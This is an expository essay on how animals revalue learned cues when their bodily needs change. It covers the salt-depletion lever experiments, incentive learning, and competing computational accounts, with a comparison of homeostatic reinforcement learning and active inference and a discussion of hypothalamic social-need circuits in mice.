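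Researchers can't switch on one type of hypothalamic neuron in healthy people, so the human evidence is less direct, and much of it concerns illness. *Cortical circuits linking peripheral inflammation to affective states* describes imaging studies in which activity in the insula increased after researchers provoked an immune response. In patients with arthritis, a drug that blocks an inflammatory signal changed activity in the insula before it reduced inflammation in the joints. The insula may have detected a change in the immune system early, but its activity could also reflect a change in pain or an effect of the drug on some other signal to the brain. Imaging alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

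Katsumi and colleagues place energy regulation at the core of what the brain does and suggest that other abilities, including perception and emotion, build on it. In their account, areas of cortex with a simpler layered structure start predictions about the body and the outside world. These predictions meet signals from the body in the rear of the insula.

Their main human evidence is the imaging study of people at rest described earlier. Its researchers chose the cortical areas by matching them to areas that connect directly to the hypothalamus and brainstem in other mammals. They found two overlapping networks, already known as the default mode network and the salience network, and the pattern reappeared in a second sample. In other studies, activity in these networks varied with the heartbeat at rest, and tasks that engage control of the heart and blood vessels activated parts of them.

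The mouse experiments fit one piece of this proposal well. Livneh and colleagues found signs of both a present and a future bodily state in the insula, where Katsumi and colleagues would expect signals from the body to meet predictions. The source of the prediction was the amygdala in mice, but it is simply layered cortex in the proposal. This difference may be mostly a matter of naming, because Katsumi and colleagues use a wide definition of "limbic" cortex that has traditionally included the amygdala.

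Katsumi and colleagues also suggest that bodily relevance influences which surprises the brain learns from. They point out that limbic areas of cortex are functionally connected with the midbrain areas that contain dopamine neurons. The idea is plausible, and the dopamine experiments show that at least some learning works this way. But those experiments concern salt and water, so they don't show that animals learn the layout of a new place, or that people learn a language, because doing so helps them budget energy.

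Finding signals about the body in the insula isn't much evidence that the cortex's main function is to regulate the body, since the insula is where anyone would have looked for them first. Katsumi and colleagues' case would be stronger if researchers found a result like Litvak and colleagues' in a part of the default mode network with no obvious bodily function. For example, if disrupting activity there stopped a person's heart rate from rising before an effort they still expected, it would be hard to explain that region's role as just memory or attention.

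## What happens to learned values when the body's needs change?

A value that an animal learns in one bodily state can be badly wrong in another. Suppose a rat with plenty of sodium in its body has often heard a tone before a squirt of very salty water, and has learned to give the tone a value of −1.3. If the rat then runs short of sodium, the tone predicts what it needs, but the stored value is still −1.3. The rat could correct the value by tasting the salty water again, but it would have to approach something it has learned to avoid, and a severe shortage of sodium can be fatal.

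Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, explain what the rat would need to know to correct the value without fresh experience. Leaving out chance, the value of a situation $s_t$ in a bodily state $m$ is

$$V(s_t, m) = r(s_t, m) + \gamma\, r(s_{t+1}, m) + \gamma^2 r(s_{t+2}, m) + \dots,$$

where $r$ is the reward at each step and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. A model-free learner stores only the total. When $m$ changes it can't work out the new total, just as a shopper who remembers only the final sum on a receipt can't work out the new bill after one price goes up.

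A model-based learner can add up the rewards again when the body's state changes, but it needs to know what those rewards are in the new state. A rat that has never been short of sodium has no memory of how good salt tastes during a shortage. It must therefore predict that the tone leads to salt, not just to something unpleasant, and have some way other than memory to value salt in its present condition.

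### A lever that predicted disgusting salt

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested whether rats can do this. A metal lever sometimes came out of the wall of a chamber while a sound played. Eight seconds later the lever withdrew, and a tube squirted a 9% salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater, into the rat's mouth, whether or not the rat had pressed the lever. A lever on the opposite wall, with a different sound, was followed by a squirt of sugar solution, and a third lever was followed by nothing. The 12 rats soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall.

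After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the body's signals of a sodium shortage. This state was presumably new to the rats, because laboratory food contains plenty of salt. The next day the salt lever came out, but no salt followed. The rats approached it the first time it appeared, and within seconds they were sniffing, grasping and nibbling it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Over 80% of them also stuck out their tongues or licked their paws, as rats do when something tastes good, although they hadn't yet tasted salt in their new state.

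Only the rats' response to the salt lever changed. They approached the sugar lever about as much as before and still ignored the lever that predicted nothing. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that the sugar training may have contributed to the change, because the rats had already learned to find one metal lever attractive. That wouldn't explain why they now chose the salt lever over the one that predicted nothing.

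Later that day the rats tasted the salt solution again and mostly reacted as if they liked it. Pairing the lever with this newly pleasant taste didn't make it any more attractive. After five days with free access to salt, the rats partly returned to avoiding the lever, although they hadn't tasted the 9% solution since the day of the test. This reversal is weaker evidence than the original change, because by then the rats had tasted the solution in both states and could have remembered how it tasted in each.

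In 21 other rats, the researchers measured Fos, a protein that neurons make after a burst of activity. When salt-depleted rats saw the salt lever, Fos was 1,700% higher than in normal rats in one part of the nucleus accumbens and more than 450% higher in the ventral tegmental area, where many dopamine neurons are. Salt depletion without the lever had smaller effects. But the groups were small, and a rise of more than 300% in the orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, wasn't statistically significant. The rats that saw the lever may also have moved and gnawed more, which could itself have raised Fos.

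An earlier experiment avoids this last problem by using tones, which a rat can't approach or gnaw. In *Dynamic Computation of Incentive Salience*, Tindell, Smith and colleagues (2009) recorded from neurons in the ventral pallidum, which receives signals from the nucleus accumbens. At first the neurons fired strongly to a tone that predicted sugar but not to one that predicted intense salt. Once the rats were short of sodium, the neurons fired at least as strongly to the salt tone as to the sugar tone, before the rats had tasted salt again.

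Neither experiment measured dopamine release. Cone and colleagues recorded a dopamine response to a salt cue, but it developed only after the animals had experienced salt during a shortage, so the immediate attraction to the lever may not depend on that response.

### Wanting and liking

Robinson and Berridge describe the change in the rats as a change in incentive salience, the quality that makes a cue or reward grab an animal's attention and attract it. They call this "wanting" and distinguish it from "liking", the pleasure of the reward itself, and from what the animal has learned to expect. In their theory, the brain recalculates incentive salience each time the animal meets a cue, by combining what the animal has learned about the cue with the current state of its body and brain.

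They apply the same idea to addiction. If a new state can make a cue for something disgusting attractive, drugs that act on the same circuits might make cues for an already pleasant drug almost irresistible. The salt experiment supports this only in part, because salt did taste good to the depleted rats, so they wanted something they would have liked. People with addictions can crave a drug they no longer enjoy, which is harder to explain.

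### Rats that had to taste first

Rats are much less flexible when they have to work for an outcome. The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine showed this in a series of experiments, which Byrnes reviews in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024). In a classic version, hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. The experimenters then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry, and disconnected the lever and chain so that the rats couldn't learn anything new. Only the sugar water would relieve thirst, yet the rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain.

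Other rats had received pellets and sugar water while thirsty before they saw the lever or chain. When these rats were later tested while thirsty, they pressed the lever much more than they pulled the chain. Dickinson and Balleine call this incentive learning. An animal learns how good a food or drink is in a particular state by consuming it in that state.

Changes in hunger have similar effects. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues taught hungry rats to press a lever for pellets, then tested them when they were no longer hungry. The rats showed no detectable drop in pressing unless, between training and the test, they had eaten the pellets while not hungry. Likewise, rats that learned to press for an unfamiliar food while full didn't press more when hungry unless they had first eaten that food while hungry.

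A world model alone doesn't ensure that an animal's learned values change with its needs. Dayan and Berridge describe a 1952 experiment in which rats learned a maze while thirsty. When the rats were hungry instead, they kept heading for the water and ignored a place with food. They switched only after tasting the food while hungry. A hungry rat may therefore fail to go to food even when it has had the chance to learn where the food is.

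Salt isn't an exception when the animal has to act to get it. In 1983 Dickinson and a colleague trained some rats to press a lever for salt water and gave them plain water without any pressing. Other rats pressed for plain water and got salt water without pressing. The experimenters then made both groups short of sodium and disconnected the lever. How much the rats pressed depended on the shortage and on how much salt water they had tasted in training. But the two groups pressed equally often, whether or not pressing had produced the salt water. The need seems to have made the rats more active in a place they associated with salt, without making the action that led to salt more valuable.

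### Adjusting a stored value

One explanation for the salt lever is that the brain keeps the old value and adjusts it to suit the body's current state. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, express this as

$$\tilde V(s_t) = \tilde r(r_t, \kappa) + \gamma V(s_{t+1}),$$

where $\tilde V$ is the cue's incentive salience, $r_t$ is the learned value of the reward that the cue immediately predicts, and $V(s_{t+1})$ is the stored value of what comes after. The factor $\kappa$ is 1 if the body is in the same state as during training, above 1 if the need has grown, and between 0 and 1 if it has shrunk. Each appetite has its own $\kappa$, so a shortage of salt affects cues for salt but not cues for sugar.

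In the simpler version of the model, $\tilde r = \kappa r_t$. This works for a cue that becomes more or less attractive, but it can't turn a disgusting cue into an attractive one. With $r_t = -1.3$ and $\kappa = 5$, the salt cue would become even more repulsive, with a value of −6.5. For such cases Zhang and colleagues use $\tilde r = r_t + \log \kappa$, which gives about +0.3. They rejected negative values of $\kappa$ because the most disliked of several salt solutions would then become the most liked.

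The model describes the salt results without explaining them. Zhang and colleagues have to choose between multiplying and adding according to whether the value changes sign, and the model doesn't fix the size of $\kappa$ in advance. A more basic difficulty is that a stored value of −1.3 could have come from salt, a bitter taste or an electric shock. To apply the salt factor to the right cue, the brain must already know that the cue predicts salt. Dayan and Berridge make this criticism, although Berridge helped develop the model. They conclude that the brain needs a model of what follows the cue, not just a stored value.

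In the equation, $\kappa$ changes only the reward that comes next, so cues further from the reward keep their old values. Zhang and colleagues tested this in rats by presenting two cues in sequence, followed by sugar. Neurons in the ventral pallidum increased their firing most to the second cue, both after repeated large doses of amphetamine followed by a month's wait and after a single dose just before the test.

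### Predicting the taste itself

Dayan and Berridge propose instead that the salt lever makes the brain predict a salty taste, and that the body's current state determines whether that taste is good or bad. They apply this to Pavlovian learning, in which a cue predicts an outcome regardless of what the animal does. Many theorists had assumed that such learning was purely model-free. The simplest version of the proposal requires no planning and goes back to Pavlov, who thought that a cue comes to activate some of the same sensory areas of the brain as the outcome it predicts.

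When rats whose neocortex has been removed become short of sodium, they can still change how they respond to something they learned about salt. So this change doesn't require the neocortex, though intact rats may normally use it.

Dayan and Berridge consider two reasons why actions might be different. One is that a rat may value an action's outcome by remembering how good it was, and it has no such memory for a new state. The other, based on work by Nathaniel Daw and colleagues, is that the rat can estimate the new value but is unsure of it because the state is unfamiliar. The estimate behind an old habit is more certain, so the habit controls behaviour until tasting the outcome reduces the rat's uncertainty. If the second explanation is right, rats with little training should depend less on tasting the outcome, because their habits are weaker.

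This account explains more than an adjustable stored value does, but it is less complete. Dayan and Berridge acknowledge that nobody has yet worked out an algorithm for the Pavlovian calculation.

### An innate rule that responds to a learned prediction

Byrnes discussed the salt lever in *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* (2020), where he asked how innate circuits below the cortex could detect that a rat was thinking about salt. He considered three possibilities:

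- The cortex constantly predicts its own inputs, so innate circuits could read off its prediction for the signal from the salt taste buds.
- Innate circuits could reward the cortex for sending a particular signal whenever the rat tastes salt. Byrnes became sceptical of this, because the cortex might learn to send the signal whenever the rat was short of salt, whatever it was thinking about.
- A separate group of neurons could learn which patterns in the cortex come before the taste of salt. This was his favourite, and it is the same kind of predictor that he uses to explain how a child comes to fear the thought of a spider.

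An innate rule would then reward the rat when it expects salt and its body is short of sodium. Byrnes later revised this rule, because rewarding the thought of salt would presumably let a rat get reward by daydreaming. He proposed that the reward depends on the expectation growing stronger, with a penalty if the rat gives up the idea.

Byrnes has since marked the post as deprecated. In the 2024 replacement, he distinguishes predictors of specific bodily reactions, such as salivating at salt, from a much larger predictor of how good things are in general. The general predictor can give value to an action whose benefit comes much later, but it relies on past experience. The specific predictors feed into innate rules that depend on the body's current needs, but these predictors respond weakly to anything more than a few seconds or steps away. Salt came immediately after the salt lever withdrew,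 so the innate rule could respond. A rat that presses a lever for pellets still has to walk to the food tray and open a flap, so it relies on the general predictor and on what it learned before its needs changed.

In Balleine's first study of incentive learning, rats that had learned to press a lever while hungry kept pressing when full, but they rarely opened the flap to get the food. Rats that had learned while full pressed slowly when hungry, but they often opened the flap. Both groups therefore adjusted flap opening, the action closer to the food, to their current hunger, but did not adjust pressing. The smell of food at the flap might have explained this, but a more systematic study in 1995 also found that incentive learning mattered less for actions closer to the outcome.

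Dickinson had a similar experience himself. On holiday in Sicily, he ate watermelon in the afternoon, then drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he happily set off to find more watermelon, and felt sick only when he was close enough to the stalls to see the fruit. In a 2026 update, Byrnes concedes that his account is too simple here, because once Dickinson had gagged on the watermelon, even the distant idea of eating it would probably have made him feel sick.

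### Does it matter more that it is a cue, or that it is close?

The table below shows what each of the three explanations predicts the first time a need arises. The entries for needs without an innate detector and the entry for actions in the first row follow from each explanation's assumptions.

| | Cue just before the outcome | Action several steps before the outcome | Need with no innate detector |
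|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Value changes at once | Outside the model; if the equation applied, little change | No change without learning, because no $\kappa$ responds to the need |
| Dayan and Berridge | Value changes at once if the brain predicts the particular outcome | Usually no change until the animal has tasted the outcome in the new state | No change without learning, because nothing gives the outcome a new value |
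| Byrnes | Value changes at once | No change until the animal has experienced the outcome in the new state | No change, unless the situation resembles one the animal has experienced |

Testing a need that has no detector, such as a shortage of a vitamin the animal can't taste, therefore wouldn't distinguish between the theories. A better test would separate the type of learning from the distance to the outcome. Researchers could let one rat press a lever that squirts salt straight into its mouth, and give another rat a cue that comes well before the salt, with distractions in between. Byrnes's account predicts that a sudden shortage of sodium would change the value of the lever press more than that of the distant cue. If cues are special regardless of their distance from the outcome, the cue's value should change more.

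The existing evidence favours distance. Besides the flap results, Dayan and Berridge cite experiments in which changing a food's value immediately affected animals' responses to the cue just before it, but had less effect on their responses to an earlier cue that predicted that one. They recognise this gradient too, so their disagreement with Byrnes is partly about emphasis.

Byrnes's account is also quite flexible. Each specific predictor may have its own reach, and he admits that he can usually think of several explanations for a given result. The rats without a neocortex are harder for his account to explain, because his predictors get their inputs mainly from the cortex. The predictors could still work if older brain areas or the thalamus supplied enough information, but he would need to show that they do.

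### Which needs work the first time?

Sodium is the best candidate for a need that immediately changes the value of a learned prediction. An innate rule would be especially useful here because a shortage can be rare and dangerous, so an animal may have little chance to practise. But Byrnes points out that the rats may have been slightly short of salt before and eaten slightly salty food then, so they could have generalised from that experience. He thinks this is less likely than an innate rule, but the experiment doesn't rule it out.

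Experimenters can easily miss such experience. When researchers repeated the thirst experiment with a weaker sugar solution, the rats pressed for it as soon as they were thirsty, without any special exposure. Dickinson and Balleine got the same result. They suggested that weak sugar water tastes like plain water, so the rats had already done their incentive learning by drinking water when thirsty throughout their lives.

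This also makes hunger and thirst harder to classify than sodium. Both needs can immediately change how an animal responds to food or water that is close, but their effect on actions further from the food or water depends on the animal having eaten or drunk something similar in the same state. Most animals get that experience every day, so the limitation appears mainly with unfamiliar foods. For a need with no innate detector, an animal would have to learn the new value of even a cue that comes just before the outcome.

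Elephants may face the same limitation with salt. Robinson and Berridge mention reports that Kenyan elephants, after eating salty rock in a volcanic cave, follow the smell of the volcano's smoke back to the mountain for more. If elephants are like rats, an elephant short of salt for the first time might find the salty rock attractive as soon as it reached the cave. But an elephant might not walk a long way there unless it had eaten salt during an earlier shortage. The reports don't establish whether these elephants had eaten salt while short of it.

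## Are drives rewards to be collected or predictions to be fulfilled?

When a rat short of sodium approaches a lever it used to avoid, something in its brain must treat low sodium as a state to get out of. In Keramati and Gutkin's theory (HRRL), getting out of that state is a reward that the rat learns to collect. In active inference, which does without reward, the rat expects to have enough sodium and approaches the lever because doing so should make that expectation true.

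The two theories describe a need with nearly the same mathematics. They disagree about how the brain turns the need into action, and especially about whether it keeps the animal's wants separate from its beliefs.

### Expecting to stay alive

An animal can survive in only a few of the states its body could be in. According to active inference, its brain has a model that gives these states a high probability and all others a low one. Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a sensation $y$:

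$$\text{surprise} = -\ln P(y).$$

A sensation with a probability of 0.9 has a surprise of 0.1, and one with a probability of 0.001 has a surprise of 6.9. Surprise here means improbability, not a feeling. Pezzulo and colleagues point out that being out of water is surprising in this sense for a goldfish.

The brain usually can't calculate surprise directly, because it would have to consider every possible cause of the sensation. It can instead reduce a related quantity, the variational free energy:

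$$F = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[Q(x)\,\|\,P(x \mid y)\big] - \ln P(y).$$

Here $x$ is the hidden cause of the sensation, such as the body's actual temperature, and $Q(x)$ is the brain's current belief about it, meaning a set of probabilities that needn't be conscious. The first term measures how far this belief is from the best conclusion the model could draw. It is never negative, so free energy is never lower than surprise. An animal that feels hot can lower $F$ by improving its belief about its temperature, which is perception, or by moving into the shade, which changes $y$.

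To plan, the animal also has to consider sensations it hasn't had yet. Active inference scores each possible plan $\pi$ by its expected free energy, and the animal favours plans with low scores:

$$G(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{Q(y \mid \pi)}\big[-\ln C(y)\big] - I(\pi).$$

$C(y)$ is the prior preference, the probability the animal gives to each outcome in advance because of the kind of animal it is. The first part of the score is therefore low for plans that should lead to preferred outcomes. The second part, $I(\pi)$, is how much the animal expects to learn about the state of the world.

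Suppose an elephant's prior preference is 0.9 for finding water and 0.1 for finding none. Its surprise is 0.1 if it finds water and 2.3 if it doesn't, a difference of 2.2. Two routes lead to water with equal certainty, but one crosses a ridge from which the elephant can see which of two other waterholes is full. If each was equally likely to be the full one, the view is worth $\ln 2$, or about 0.7, nearly a third as much as finding water. The elephant therefore takes the ridge route.

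### A need as a form of surprise

If an animal's preferred values for a bodily variable $h$ follow a normal distribution around $h^*$ with variance $\sigma^2$, the surprise of any value is

$$-\ln p(h) = \frac{(h-h^*)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant}.$$

This is a drive that grows with the square of the deviation. Its weight depends on the precision, $1/\sigma^2$, which is high when the animal tolerates only small deviations.

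In an invented example, an animal's preferred temperature is 37°C with a $\sigma$ of 0.5, and its preferred blood concentration is 300 milliosmoles with a $\sigma$ of 5. The precisions are 4 and 0.04. At 38°C and 310 milliosmoles, each need contributes a surprise of 2, leaving out the constants. If shade would halve the temperature deviation and water would halve the concentration deviation, each would remove 1.5, so the two are equally attractive. If the $\sigma$ for temperature were only 0.25, the heat would contribute 8 and shade would remove 6, so the animal would deal with the heat first.

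The precisions supply the common scale that HRRL needs but doesn't specify, although active inference also leaves its values to evolution.

Keramati and Gutkin themselves propose that their drive is equivalent to surprise. In their version, evolution has confined each species to a limited set of internal states, and the probability of finding an animal in state $H$ is

$$p(H) \propto e^{-D(H)}.$$

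Taking the negative logarithm gives back the drive $D(H)$ plus a constant, which cancels when we subtract one drive from another to get a reward.

The match is less simple with several needs. If the preferences for food and water are independent normal distributions, the two surprises add up, and thirst has no effect on the value of food. In the earlier HRRL example, four units of food were worth 64 to an animal that was only hungry and 35 to one that was equally hungry and thirsty. If the squared deficits add up, the food is worth 64 to both. Active inference can reproduce the 35, but only with a joint distribution in which the needs aren't independent. Experiments in which one need suppresses another are therefore evidence about the shape of the distribution. They don't show whether the brain treats it as a source of reward or as a prediction.

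The distribution $p(H)$ has to describe the states that animals are built to defend, which may differ from the states they usually reach. If it described how often members of a species are in each state, a species that was usually a little hungry would come to prefer being a little hungry.

### Where the theories differ

HRRL rewards a change in drive, while active inference scores the states that the animal expects to pass through. An animal with a deficit of 10 could halve it and then remove it, or let it grow to 15 before removing it. Without discounting, as in the earlier example, HRRL gives both paths the same total reward. Active inference adds up the surprise along the way. If surprise is the square of the deficit, the total is 25 for the first path and 225 for the second, so active inference favours the direct path even without discounting.

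Confirming one of Keramati and Gutkin's predictions wouldn't favour either theory. They expect that an animal offered two outcomes, one that reduces its deviation and one that increases it by the same amount, will take the helpful one first because it discounts the future. Active inference predicts the same order without discounting. With a deficit of 4 and outcomes of 3 units, taking the helpful outcome first gives deficits of 1 and then 4, while the other order gives 7 and then 4.

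Active inference scores actions partly by the information they are expected to provide. An HRRL agent will look for information that helps it meet a need, but it needs an extra reward for curiosity to explore for any other reason.

The theories also differ in which parts of the brain they involve. In HRRL, the hypothalamus detects the need and influences dopamine neurons, which train circuits in the cortex and basal ganglia. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that one link is the orexin neurons in the hypothalamus, which respond to how deprived the animal is and excite dopamine neurons. Hormones provide another link, since dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area have receptors for ghrelin, which excites them, and for leptin and insulin, which inhibit them.

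Interoceptive inference, which applies active inference to the body's internal senses, gives the cortex a larger role. The neuroscientists Anil Seth and Lisa Feldman Barrett have each popularized such ideas. According to *Active interoceptive inference and the emotional brain*, cortical areas that control the organs send predictions down to the brainstem, where they act as set points for reflexes. Karl Friston, who developed active inference, and his colleagues have usually interpreted dopamine as a signal of confidence in a plan rather than an error in predicting reward.

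If Byrnes is right that the cortex learns from scratch, an innate expectation of a 37°C body temperature can't originate in the cortex. Interoceptive inference could still be right. *Beyond heartbeats*, a recent review, describes a hierarchy in which the brainstem and hypothalamus combine signals from the organs with control of the body before those signals reach the insula and cingulate cortex. The fixed expectations could be in these lower regions, and the cortex could learn to predict around them, though that arrangement is quite close to the one Byrnes proposes.

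In Keramati and Gutkin's view, active inference describes what the organism achieves, while HRRL describes a procedure for achieving it. The two theories would then be compatible in principle, but their claims about circuits and dopamine still conflict.

### Why not just expect to be hungry?

If "not hungry" is a belief, a starving animal seems to have easier ways to remove the prediction error than finding food. It could revise the belief to expect hunger, or it could misperceive its body as full, but in either case it would starve to death.

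Pezzulo and colleagues raise the first possibility with a thirsty animal in the hot sun that "changes her mind" and begins to predict sunburn and dehydration. Their answer is that a few priors have such high precision that experience within a lifetime hardly changes them. We can see how this works from the standard rule for combining a prior with a sensation. If the prior has mean $h^*$ and precision $\lambda_0$, and the sensation $y$ has precision $\lambda_y$, the resulting belief is

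$$\mu = \frac{\lambda_0 h^* + \lambda_y y}{\lambda_0 + \lambda_y}.$$

Suppose an animal's prior for its body temperature is 37°C with a precision of 3, and it senses 39°C with a precision of 1. Its belief is then 37.5°C. The animal senses a temperature 1.5°C higher than it predicts, and this error triggers a response such as widening the blood vessels. If the prior's precision were zero, the belief would be 39°C and there would be no error to correct.

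The formula also shows why the animal doesn't just misperceive itself as comfortable. Active inference weights the error by the precision of the sensation, so an animal that ignored its heat sensors would believe it was at 37°C and hardly respond. The precisions of the sensation and the prediction both have to be reasonably high for the animal to act.

This protects the animal but makes its belief inaccurate. In the example, the animal underestimates its temperature by 1.5 degrees when it is overheating. Pezzulo and colleagues' simulated temperature controller has the same bias, which they accept because control matters more than accuracy.

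Yon, Heyes and Press, in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, argue against treating all desires as predictions. Precision is zero-sum, so giving more weight to a prediction means giving less to the evidence against it. A prediction that works as a desire therefore can't also track the facts. To reach for a mug, someone would have to predict that their hand was already on it and give less weight to the signals showing that it wasn't. Yet people can monitor a reaching movement and correct it when something disturbs it. Yon and colleagues accept that some levels of the brain might not distinguish beliefs from desires, and object only to the claim that no level does.

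The priors also can't be completely fixed. *Allostatic Self-efficacy* describes how a higher-level prediction could temporarily move them. An animal that expects to meet an enemy lets its heart and hormones leave their usual set points so that it is ready to fight or flee. This makes active inference a better account of allostasis, but evidence about the world can then change a prior when a higher-level goal requires it, while evidence of the animal's own hunger must not change it.

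The philosopher Colin Klein turned this into a more general objection. Someone who predicts "when I am thirsty, I drink water" must keep the prediction through long periods of thirst, or it won't make them drink. But they should drop it on learning that the water is contaminated. Ordinary belief updating doesn't treat these two kinds of evidence differently. An exception for contaminated water would help, but they would need a vast number of exceptions, most for situations they have never met.

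Andy Clark, a philosopher who defends the predictive account, replies that a desire is a prediction of what the animal would observe if it acted, and that the prediction's precision determines how strongly it motivates. The theory still has to explain what makes the precision high for clean water and low for contaminated water, without assuming an inner agent that already knows which one it wants.

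### Preferences by another name

Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, argue that people on both sides have been discussing two theories as if they were one. In what they call the optimistic version, the animal acts because it stubbornly predicts good outcomes. The version with expected free energy, which dates from 2015, compares the outcomes of each plan with a separate set of preferences. (They divide expected free energy into risk and ambiguity. The terms differ from the two parts given above, but the total is the same.)

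Computer models of the newer version usually have separate tables for what the agent expects to observe in each state, how its actions change the state, and which outcomes it prefers. Junker and colleagues imagine an agent that prefers to see red but lives where everything is blue. It learns to expect blue everywhere but still prefers red. Similarly, an elephant in a drought can learn that every waterhole is dry and still prefer to find water.

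They conclude that the preferences, though called "prior beliefs", function as desires, because they guide the choice of action and don't change with the agent's beliefs about its surroundings. This seems right, and it answers most of the objections about revising beliefs. But it also means giving up the claim that a single kind of mental state explains all behaviour, which was a large part of the theory's appeal.

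In a simulation by Sajid and colleagues (2021), agents updated their preferences by the same rule as their beliefs and learned to prefer whatever outcomes they observed most often. When they met obstacles more often than the goal, they came to prefer the obstacles and seek them out. An animal that learned its bodily preferences this way would be in danger during a long food shortage.

### Byrnes's objections

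*Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* (Byrnes, 2023) raises the related objection that wanting and expecting are obviously different. Byrnes agrees that the cortex predicts its inputs and learns from its errors, but he opposes extending the word "prediction" to everything that regulates something. A thermostat "predicts" a constant room temperature only in the sense that it turns on a heater when the room gets cold, whereas a weather-forecasting computer produces a signal meant to match a future one. Using one word for both makes it easy to miss what is special about the cortex.

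He adds that the predictive description makes simple systems harder to understand. If two thermostats control one heater, which comes on only when both call for heat, anyone who thinks in terms of feedback can work out what will happen. He doubts that someone who thinks of the thermostats as making predictions could do so easily.

Byrnes's strongest argument is that correcting a prediction and improving an action are different learning problems, so the brain must use at least partly different algorithms for them. An elephant that expects a full waterhole and finds it dry sees exactly what it should have expected, but an elephant that walks a long way and finds no water doesn't find out which route it should have taken. This counts heavily against a single process that does both. It is less of a problem for the version with separate preferences, because an agent with a good enough world model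 can calculate where each route leads without trying them all. The brain would still need some method for learning actions that its model predicts badly.

### Can the theory fit any behaviour?

Byrnes also calls the free energy principle, from which active inference developed, an unfalsifiable tautology, and notes that its defenders, including Friston, accept this. The principle holds for anything that maintains itself, bacteria as well as people, so no observation of an animal could contradict it. A tautology can still be useful, as mathematical theorems are, but Byrnes has found no claim about the brain that the principle makes easier to understand.

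Defenders of the free energy principle usually answer by separating it from active inference. The principle is mathematics, while active inference adds the claims that the agent has beliefs about the future and chooses actions by their expected free energy, and these claims could be false. *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* finds none of Byrnes's arguments both valid and strong. It still predicts that active inference will fail as a general theory of agency, and compares it with Newtonian mechanics, which is useful despite its limits.

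The separation is fair, but it doesn't remove all the flexibility. A researcher who can choose an animal's preferences after watching it can explain almost anything it does. If a moth circles a lamp until it dies, for example, the researcher can say that it preferred the lamp. As with HRRL's movable set points, researchers can address this by measuring the preference independently before predicting the behaviour.

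### Evidence for either side

*Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control* (Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston, 2015) describes Pavlovian, habitual and goal-directed behaviour with one scheme. Other simulations in the same framework produce reflexive, anticipatory and goal-directed control of the body from different models. These results show that active inference can account for these behaviours, as Keramati and Gutkin's simulations do for HRRL, but they don't show which procedure an animal uses.

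The human experiments mostly test whether the brain predicts signals from the body. In *Exposure to false cardiac feedback alters pain perception and anticipatory cardiac frequency*, participants waiting for a painful stimulus heard a sped-up or slowed-down heartbeat that they believed was their own. The false feedback changed both their perception of the pain and their heart rate as they waited for it. So a belief about the body can affect the body as well as perception, as interoceptive inference predicts.

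*Heartbeat perception is causally linked to frontal delta oscillations* reports that slow waves of activity at the front of the brain may suppress its response to each heartbeat. The waves were more synchronised when people failed to notice a beat. The researchers suggest that the waves carry a prediction of the heartbeat, which cancels the expected signal. A general reduction in attention to the body might produce a similar pattern.

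Neither result is a problem for HRRL, which also requires predictions about the body to estimate how a drink will affect it. To decide between the theories, researchers would have to show that the need itself is a prediction. Caria and Pezzulo's *Emotion and allostatic control* extends active inference to emotion regulation, but applying the theory more widely doesn't show this either.

Some clinical evidence favours treating beliefs and desires as separate. Yon and colleagues point out that people with addictions can feel compelled to take a drug they expect not to enjoy, and that people with obsessive-compulsive disorder can feel strong urges to do things they believe will have no effect. These cases are difficult to explain with the optimistic version and easier to explain with the version that has separate preferences, although the latter still leaves unexplained why someone prefers an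 outcome they know they won't enjoy.

The mice with artificial hunger also sought food while the slow activity in their insula indicated that they were full, so at least one estimate of the body's state is separate from the signal that makes an animal eat.

Long deprivation would be a more direct test. A belief with finite precision should eventually shift towards what the animal experiences, so an animal kept short of something for months should begin to accept the shortage. A preference with its own rules needn't shift that way. Repeated dangerous sodium shortages permanently raise a rat's appetite for salt, which hints at a preference, since ordinary belief updating would have the opposite effect. Researchers would need to repeat this with other needs, and measure how hard the animals work for what they lack as well as the levels their bodies settle at, because metabolism can adapt to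 a shortage whatever the brain expects.

A test of curiosity could favour active inference. Its formula assigns a definite value to information, even when the animal can't use it to meet a need. A clue that shows which of four equally likely places contains an object should be worth twice as much as one that distinguishes between two, because $\ln 4$ is twice $\ln 2$. If hungry rats gave up food for useless clues in these proportions, HRRL could match the result only by adding a curiosity reward of exactly the same form. If they gave up no food for such clues, or gave it up for novelty regardless of how much they learned, the information term in active inference would be wrong for rats.

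## How far do social and abstract human goals rest on bodily control?

HRRL and active inference both start with a bodily variable that has a preferred value, such as the concentration of sodium in the blood. Company and justice aren't variables of this kind, but a mouse with enough food, water and warmth will still seek out other mice, and people sometimes give up food for a principle. These goals could nevertheless depend on the circuits that regulate the body. The evidence that they do is strongest for simple social behaviour in mice.

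### A need for company

Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, separated adult female mice from their sisters for up to five days and then reunited them. The longer the separation, the more time the mice spent in contact afterwards. An hour together satisfied the need that had built up over five days. All six strains tested showed this rebound, some much more strongly than others. Isolated mice didn't investigate objects more or become more anxious, so general restlessness doesn't explain the rebound.

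One group of neurons in the medial preoptic nucleus, at the front of the hypothalamus, was active during isolation, and another was active during reunion. Switching on the isolation neurons made mice that already had company seek more contact. Mice also avoided the place where this happened, as they avoid activation of their hunger neurons. Silencing the isolation neurons or switching on the reunion neurons reduced the rebound in social contact after isolation, and mice liked the place where their reunion neurons were switched on. Most reunion neurons are inhibitory, and some connect directly to isolation neurons, so company probably reduces the need for contact through this connection.

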